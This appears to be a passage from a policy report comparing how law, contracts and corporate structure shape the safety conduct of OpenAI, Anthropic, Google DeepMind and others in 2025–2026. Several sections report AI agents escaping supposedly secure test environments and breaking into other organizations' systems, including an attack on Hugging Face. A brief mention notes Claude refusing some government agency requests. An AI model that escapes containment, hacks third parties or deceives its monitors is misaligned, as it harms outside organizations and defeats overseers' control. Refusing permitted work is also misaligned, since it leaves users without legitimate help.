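State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity law. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity."

This gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California strong bargaining power when OpenAI wanted to restructure. The nonprofit planned to exchange valuable rights for shares, and either official could have asked a court to block the exchange as unfair to the charity or contrary to its purpose. Even a lawsuit that the state eventually lost might have taken a year. OpenAI was in a hurry because SoftBank, the Japanese investor that led its $40 billion funding round in 2025, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

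Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's Rob Bonta investigated for about a year and a half. Besides the conditions on safety and control, Bonta obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), which benefits the state's economy more than humanity.

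No attorney general had similar power over Google, because its parent company, Alphabet, is not a charity. Google therefore needed no official's permission when it refused to make DeepMind independent in 2021. Anthropic's charter names a public benefit, but only its stockholders can sue to enforce it.

The states' position was strongest before they let the restructuring go ahead. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. California can still enforce the promises it obtained, but undoing the restructuring would be much harder because investors have since put another $122 billion into the company.

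Charity law may also discourage people from founding nonprofits. Founders who saw OpenAI's long negotiations have a reason to start a company instead, because no official could then demand concessions if they changed its structure.

### What a prospectus discloses

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has to describe its finances, main risks, lawsuits, large shareholders and executive pay, and attach its charter and most important contracts. If the prospectus is false or misleading about something a reasonable investor would probably consider important, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. Directors can escape liability by proving they investigated with reasonable care.

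These rules required Anthropic to disclose much about itself, including its trust agreement, the founders' special share and the size of its computing commitments. OpenAI is still private and has not had to publish the contract that gives its safety committee the right of approval.

Listed companies must report every quarter. They must also disclose a cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding it is material. That rule might not cover an attack by a company's models on somebody else, such as the one on Hugging Face.

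Under these rules, a large technology firm can disclose less about its AI work, because materiality depends on a company's size. A $1 billion loss would be about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but only 0.25 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. Alphabet also does not report separate results for Google DeepMind in its American filings.

Disclosure can embarrass a company or give its critics evidence, but disclosure rules do not require the company to act safely. A developer can warn investors that its models could cause a catastrophe and lawfully keep building them. It can also black out sensitive contract terms, as Anthropic did.

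### Safety laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act apply to both companies and nonprofits. Which developers are covered under all three depends on the amount of computing used to train a model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
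| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Strictest duties generally above 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for most duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Similar | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
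| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

The two state laws let developers write their own safety frameworks. Their main effect is to make these voluntary promises binding on large developers, which break the law if they ignore a framework they have published. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model. Google broke a promise in 2025 when it delayed publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same delay would probably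 be illegal in California today.

The state fines are very small relative to the revenue of the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, based on a year of revenue at that rate. For Alphabet, it would be about $12 billion if the European Commission, which enforces the rules, counted the whole group's revenue. A large technology firm can therefore face a much bigger European fine than a startup that makes the same mistake with a similar model.

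The revenue threshold leaves an odd gap in the state laws. Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to release no product before superintelligence, could escape most of SB 53's duties even if it trained one of the world's most capable models. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory of the same size inside Microsoft could not escape them.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither state has. Most leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that helps them show they follow the EU's rules. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still binds both companies if they offer their models in Europe. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might struggle to use its powers to deal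 with an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

Applying SB 53 to that accident raises a different problem. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could reasonably disagree about whether the attack qualified.

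### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI over the attack, it cited two much older and more general laws at the start of its complaint. One is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids deceptive business practices and lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other laws. The other covers public nuisances, conditions that harm or endanger a whole community.

Before the lawsuit, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on November 16.

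The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models during testing while assuring the public that it strictly controlled those tests. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

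Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the risky conduct. Under the unfair competition law, penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted. Eighty violations would cost at most $200,000, but if each misled customer counts as a violation, a million of them could cost the company $2.5 billion.

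OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

The nuisance claim may be difficult to win. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million after California cities and counties used the same doctrine over lead paint in homes, but two years later a California judge rejected nuisance claims against makers of opioid painkillers. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so the state has to rely heavily on the danger that OpenAI's continued testing poses to others. If the claim succeeds, though, a court could supervise internal testing directly,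 which the safety laws barely do.

Bonta could bring the same claims against Google or Anthropic, since neither law depends on OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. In June, Florida sued the company and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. By November, at least eight states had sued over the chatbot, according to Boone.

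### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also influence developers as customers. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without a human making the decision.

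That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to remove most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

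On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never have a veto over the military. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

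Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

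Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The other is a broader procurement law from 2018. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that only that court was reviewing the designation under the 2018 law, while a district court in San Francisco was hearing the challenge to the designation under the 2010 law.

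District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She had temporarily blocked the measures in March. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. The government had originally warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it produced no evidence that Anthropic could access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The judge struck down that designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

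The appeals court ruled the opposite way on the second designation. On September 25, it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). So Anthropic remained on one of the Pentagon's two blacklists. On October 13, it asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

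### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected leaders should make military decisions. Trump wrote that the choice of how to fight belongs to the commander in chief, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a missile manufacturer does not normally choose the targets. A Pentagon official also said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic had suggested the military call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, an arrangement no commander would want to rely on during an attack.

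The appeals court accepted a related practical concern, that a heavily restricted model might stop working unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The concern has some basis, because Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

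Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Because elected officials command the military, they have a good reason to reject a contract with limits they dislike, but a much weaker reason to punish a supplier's unrelated business. If the country needs a company's technology badly enough to take it without the company's consent, Congress can decide when the government may do so, and a court can review each case.

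The Pentagon's purchasing power did not make Anthropic give up its two limits. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was far more serious. Anthropic told the court that reinstating all the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by at least half, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. A startup with less cash, or one trying to raise money that month, might well have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

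Purchasing power works better on the industry as a whole than on a single developer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google signed one in April. A developer can keep its own model out of a particular use, but the government can usually find another developer. Anthropic kept some influence because its technology was hard to replace. In April, while the dispute was in court, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

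Anthropic's legal form gave it little extra protection, because neither procurement law treated suppliers differently based on their corporate status. Its directors could cite a public benefit when they turned down the money, but an ordinary corporation's board could probably have defended the same choice as good for the company's reputation. The founders' agreement on the two limits probably mattered more than either legal argument.

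### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has also asked developers to make voluntary safety commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord is not limited to future systems that surpass humans.

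On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the companies must hire auditors a month before they know the standards.

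The accord does not make any of this compulsory, but a company that falsely told customers or investors it had met the commitments could break consumer protection or securities law. The companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, which buys their products and controls exports of advanced chips. After the dispute with Anthropic, they know the administration may punish a company that refuses its demands. This pressure could make the commitments more effective, but it depends on the president's priorities and gives no protection against a president who wants developers to move faster.

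### Chinese developers and the state

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are privately controlled, but the Chinese state has more power over them than the American government has over American developers. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services with the internet regulator, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Officials can therefore stop a public launch without a court order. The rules concentrate on political content, privacy and social stability, so a strict review does not necessarily address catastrophic risks. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese counterpart to Anthropic would find it very hard to refuse a request from the military and then challenge the government in court.

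The Chinese state also influences these companies through money, computing power and access to officials. State-backed funds have invested in the developer Zhipu, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between business leaders and President Xi Jinping in February 2025. Chinese officials have encouraged developers to use domestic chips, even when Nvidia's would work better. This influence doesn't mean that the state directs everyday research. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, with little government attention, and Chinese developers compete hard with one another. But a founder who holds a majority of the votes has much less freedom to defy the government in China than in the United States, and the same would be true of a nonprofit's board.

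## Do the three kinds of developer behave differently on safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both built a public mission into their legal structure, lead the two most detailed comparisons of developers' safety practices, but other startups come last in both. In 2025 and 2026, developers of every kind weakened their written promises, and their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

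### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

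The table shows the overall scores and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

| Company | How it began | Overall score | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Startup | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Now part of a large technology firm | 2.01 | C | C | D |
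| Meta | Large technology firm | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Startup | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Large technology firm | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | Startup | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Startup | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | Startup | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Startups rank both first and last. The five startups average 1.0, and the three large technology firms average 1.4. If xAI is counted with the large firms because SpaceX now owns it, the startups average 1.1 and the large firms 1.2. OpenAI is the only developer under a nonprofit, so there is no spread within that group.

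Differences between the three groups' averages account for about 25 percent of the variation in the nine companies' scores. Sorting the companies at random into groups of five, three and one would also account for 25 percent on average. (This share is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of companies minus one, or 2/8.) By this measure, the kind of developer predicts a company's score no better than a random label would.

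None of the nine companies had run trials of how much its flagship model would help a person cause serious harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished their tests.

### What the safety frameworks promise

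Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, looked only at written policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored three of the four main topics, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

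| Kind of developer | Scores (percent) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under a nonprofit | OpenAI 33 | 33 |
| Startups | Anthropic 34, xAI 16, Magic 11, Cohere 8 | 17 |
| Large technology firms | G42 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18, Amazon 18, Nvidia 16, Naver 10 | 18 |

Again, the startups and large firms have nearly the same average score, but the startups' scores vary much more. Without Anthropic, the startups would average 12 percent. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, may have placed third partly because SaferAI helped write its framework.

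A company's kind shows more clearly in where it scored well than in its total score. Amazon, which has a huge cloud business to protect, scored highest for measures against theft of its models. Microsoft did best at naming the executives who own each risk and at internal audit. OpenAI tied for first on oversight by a board committee, and Anthropic was far ahead on oversight from outside the board because of its trust. Each company seems to have written down what it already had in place. A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

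Large firms did not always draw on their corporate experience. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent on governance, below the median of 20 percent, partly because its framework did not identify who made decisions.

Developers often make similar safety promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Once one developer has published a framework, others can easily adopt its structure.

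Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a promise exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. They scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Comparisons with different winners

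In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues studied 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. They scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, but they may still have protected them, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it.

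The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. Its December 2025 edition checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 items, such as the data and computing power they had used. IBM, a large technology firm that does not compete at the frontier, scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon finished in the middle, so a public mission did not put a developer near the top on this measure.

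Even the ranking of two large technology firms depends on the measure. In the SaferAI study, Meta's framework scored one point more than Google DeepMind's because Meta described threats in more detail and Google's wording left more to its discretion. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and testing, ranks Google well ahead of Meta.

Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did, without giving scores. Because OpenAI's legal structure has changed, its behavior can also be compared across structures. Lévesque concludes that all three companies put money first because building frontier AI requires them to keep raising it. In *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of the study, Lévesque adds that stock market listings make the pressure worse.

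This explanation fits much of the history of all three companies. But if all of them face strong commercial pressure, comparing them can't show how they would behave without it. They may also give in to that pressure to different degrees. Anthropic risked billions of dollars of revenue by refusing to drop its two limits on military use, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always put money first.

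### Weaker promises

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

| Developer | When | Main changes |
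| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to rivals, then added a second, narrower framework |
| xAI | February to August 2025 | Removed specific danger thresholds and a promise of outside tests of its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Made danger levels vaguer, stopped naming the councils responsible and allowed comparisons with rivals' risks |
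| Anthropic | February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not |

Google's earlier framework gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous speed-up. The later version mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which is much harder to test. xAI's draft framework contained thresholds for cyberattack ability that its Grok 4 model later exceeded. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a final framework without those thresholds the next month. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company does not explain such changes, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from its commitments.

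OpenAI wrote its second framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain points out that under this framework OpenAI only "may" seek outside input, and that it mostly covers models released to outsiders. The older Preparedness Framework is stricter and remains in force, but breaking the new one is what exposes OpenAI to fines under SB 53. Because SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments, it gives them a reason to commit to less.

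OpenAI also let the stricter document go out of date. It had promised to consider revisions at least once a year, but as of September 2026 it had last updated the framework in April 2025. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for the most dangerous class of model before OpenAI built one, but OpenAI put its Astra model in that class for cyberattacks without having set them out. In August it announced that it would update the framework.

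Anthropic's change went in the same direction, but the company explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues hold up as an example to others. One of the institute's reviewers was much harsher, judging that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." That is too strong, because OpenAI and Google had already loosened their frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's older policy also required it to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, but the company still dropped its promise to pause.

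Under several safety frameworks, developers now measure danger partly by what competitors have released. A startup with a trust, a company under a nonprofit and two large technology firms all adopted some version of this rule, as the theory of a race predicts for rivals of any kind.

### Late reports and test incidents

In 2025, a large firm, a startup and a company under a nonprofit all released models with late or missing safety reports. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, despite promising in its framework to share test results, and published one about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Anthropic, another startup, has the best record of the four, having generally published a report with each major model. Since January 2026, California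 has required large developers to publish such reports on time, so publishing on time is now weaker evidence of a developer's own priorities.

Written policy and conduct also differ in the treatment of staff. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblower policies by June 2026. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing the company.

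The test incidents of 2026 affected every kind of developer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describe OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaping supposedly secure internal environments and hacking into companies. Not For Private Gain adds that Meta's models also gained access to another organization's systems, and that the models at both Anthropic and Meta had accidentally been left in an environment that was not sealed off. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

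OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was arguably the most serious of these incidents. But ranking the developers by number of incidents would be a mistake, because a company that runs many realistic tests has more chances to fail, and one that monitors its models poorly may not notice when they escape. Nobody can calculate incident rates without knowing how many comparable tests each developer ran. The incidents do show that having a trust, a nonprofit parent or a large firm's security department did not reliably prevent basic containment failures.

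### Restraint that cost something

A decision that loses a developer money or delays its work is better evidence of its priorities than a policy document. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all said they could support a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped too, and none of the three companies had offered to pause first.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back some work on their own. Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

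Those few days are only 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals are free to keep training. The low figure therefore shows how little one developer can achieve alone, as Gan's model also suggests, and is a poor measure of Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic could also easily afford the delay, since its cash could probably cover a pause of several months.

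OpenAI paused some training and testing in the summer, when Astra was approaching the framework's most dangerous level for cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain, and later disclosed another pause in September. The framework influenced the first pause, but that pause also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had to repair its systems and answer state officials. Any developer in that position might have stopped for a while. The two releases that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee delayed are better evidence of the nonprofit's influence, although nobody outside knows what OpenAI lost by delaying them.

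Google, Meta and xAI have not announced comparable pauses. This is the clearest difference in conduct between the two mission-bound developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest, but it is based on only three or four decisions in a single year. Anthropic and OpenAI also had more to gain from announcing restraint, because both were asking governments and rivals to slow down. A large firm that delayed a model for safety might tell nobody, or might call the delay a product decision.

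### How little a ranking proves

Seven of the developers in the institute's index also appear in the table at the start of this report: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The two with a public mission in their legal structure rank first and second. Seven companies form 21 possible pairs, so if the ranking had nothing to do with legal structure, these two would still take the top two places 1 time in 21, or nearly 5 percent of the time.

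With all nine companies in the index, the chance falls to 1 in 36. But these calculations assume that someone chose the groups before seeing the scores. A researcher could also have compared companies by country, age, founder control, type of customer or whether they publish their models' weights. If five such comparisons were independent and each had a 1 in 21 chance of producing a striking result, there would be a 22 percent chance of at least one.

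Agreement between several rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scorers read many of the same documents about the same companies. A second list led by Anthropic and OpenAI therefore does not independently confirm the first.

More data may not be available soon. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris found only 4 such companies among 96 American AI startups, and few of those train frontier models. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a summary of a legal working paper, does not generalize from OpenAI and Anthropic because two firms are too few.

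### Other reasons the leaders might lead

Even a ranking that could not be due to chance would not establish what caused the differences. Anthropic's founders worried about AI before they designed the trust, and that worry could explain both the trust and the company's safety research. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that differences in governance may have shaped how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to controversial military contracts. But the founders' views on surveillance and autonomous weapons would explain Anthropic's refusal equally well. Separating the effect of governance from that of leaders' views would require a company that changed its leaders but kept its structure, or the reverse.

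The closest examples show no consistent pattern. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index without changing its legal form. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the edition after it joined SpaceX, but it had given up its public benefit status long before. OpenAI's grade fell slightly after its restructuring, while most other companies' grades fell or stayed the same.

A developer's resources and position also affect how it behaves on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest scores and make the strongest public models. They can afford large safety teams, and their models are dangerous enough for governments and journalists to demand tests. Mistral and DeepSeek have less money and can argue that more capable models already exist. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has a similar problem separating causes when it compares six ways of governing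 AI. The most capable systems also have the weakest formal rules, so six cases cannot show whether capability or weak rules cause the trouble.

A developer's customers affect the harms it is likely to cause. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while Meta and xAI put chatbots into social networks that teenagers use. The institute marked Meta down over children's safety and xAI over sexualized images of real people, including minors. A company that sells coding tools to banks would probably avoid both problems whatever its legal form.

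Publishing model weights is another such choice. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a project that tests how models behave when they act as agents. The project found large differences between models, and open-weight models did worst. Testing models this way comes closer to measuring conduct than scoring policy documents does. But both startups and large firms develop open models, so the result does not show a difference between the three kinds of developer.

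Scorers also reward disclosure. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, that would happen only 1 time in 126. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer. But the answers also gave reviewers favorable evidence they could not get elsewhere, and answering was one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai scored a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, which didn't answer.

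Some criteria award points for legal form, so using the total score to show that structure improves safety is partly circular. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators assesses whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit, and an evidence sheet on the subject (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to assist a careful rival.

Removing the governance scores gives a rough idea of how much circular scoring matters. In the institute's index, the other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, so OpenAI's lead over Google nearly disappears. In the SaferAI study, the three remaining topics average 33 percent for OpenAI, 29 for Anthropic, and 23 for both Google and Meta. The two mission-bound developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, still lead in both, so circular scoring does not explain their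 whole lead.

### Checking the predictions

The theory predicted that large technology firms would guard against everyday failures more than against rare catastrophes. Google DeepMind's grades fit that prediction, with a C for current harms and a D for existential safety. But Anthropic's grades fall further, from B- to D+, and Meta does badly on both. Every kind of developer neglects catastrophic risks relative to ordinary ones, probably because nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems and customers don't ask developers to work on it. As the theory predicted, Google became less cautious once ChatGPT threatened its search business. There has been no test yet of whether large firms would keep paying for safety research if AI earned less than expected.

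Startups were expected to make stronger safety commitments than large firms while their founders held control. Anthropic did, but xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not, although founders have great power at all of them. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had not done so two years later. Founder control seems to increase the influence of whatever the founders already believe, which would explain why startups vary so much in both studies.

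Anthropic also weakened its pause promise the same month it raised $30 billion, which matches the prediction that startups retreat on safety around big funding rounds. But it raised money so often that almost any date would have fallen close to a round. There is much stronger support for the prediction that founders worried about AI would keep building it. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all warned that AI could be catastrophic, and they all run companies that train frontier models.

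OpenAI is the only test of the prediction about nonprofits that try to stay at the frontier. It took on investors and loosened its promises much as its rivals did, but its nonprofit committee still delayed two releases. These rankings include no nonprofits funded by donations, because none of them trains a frontier model.

The rival explanation is that a developer's position in the race may matter more than what kind of organization it is. This accounts for the weaker pause promises at four leading developers and the clauses about competitors, but it explains less well why the leading companies differ from one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete closely, yet Anthropic has the best record of publishing safety reports on time, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have announced pauses in training.
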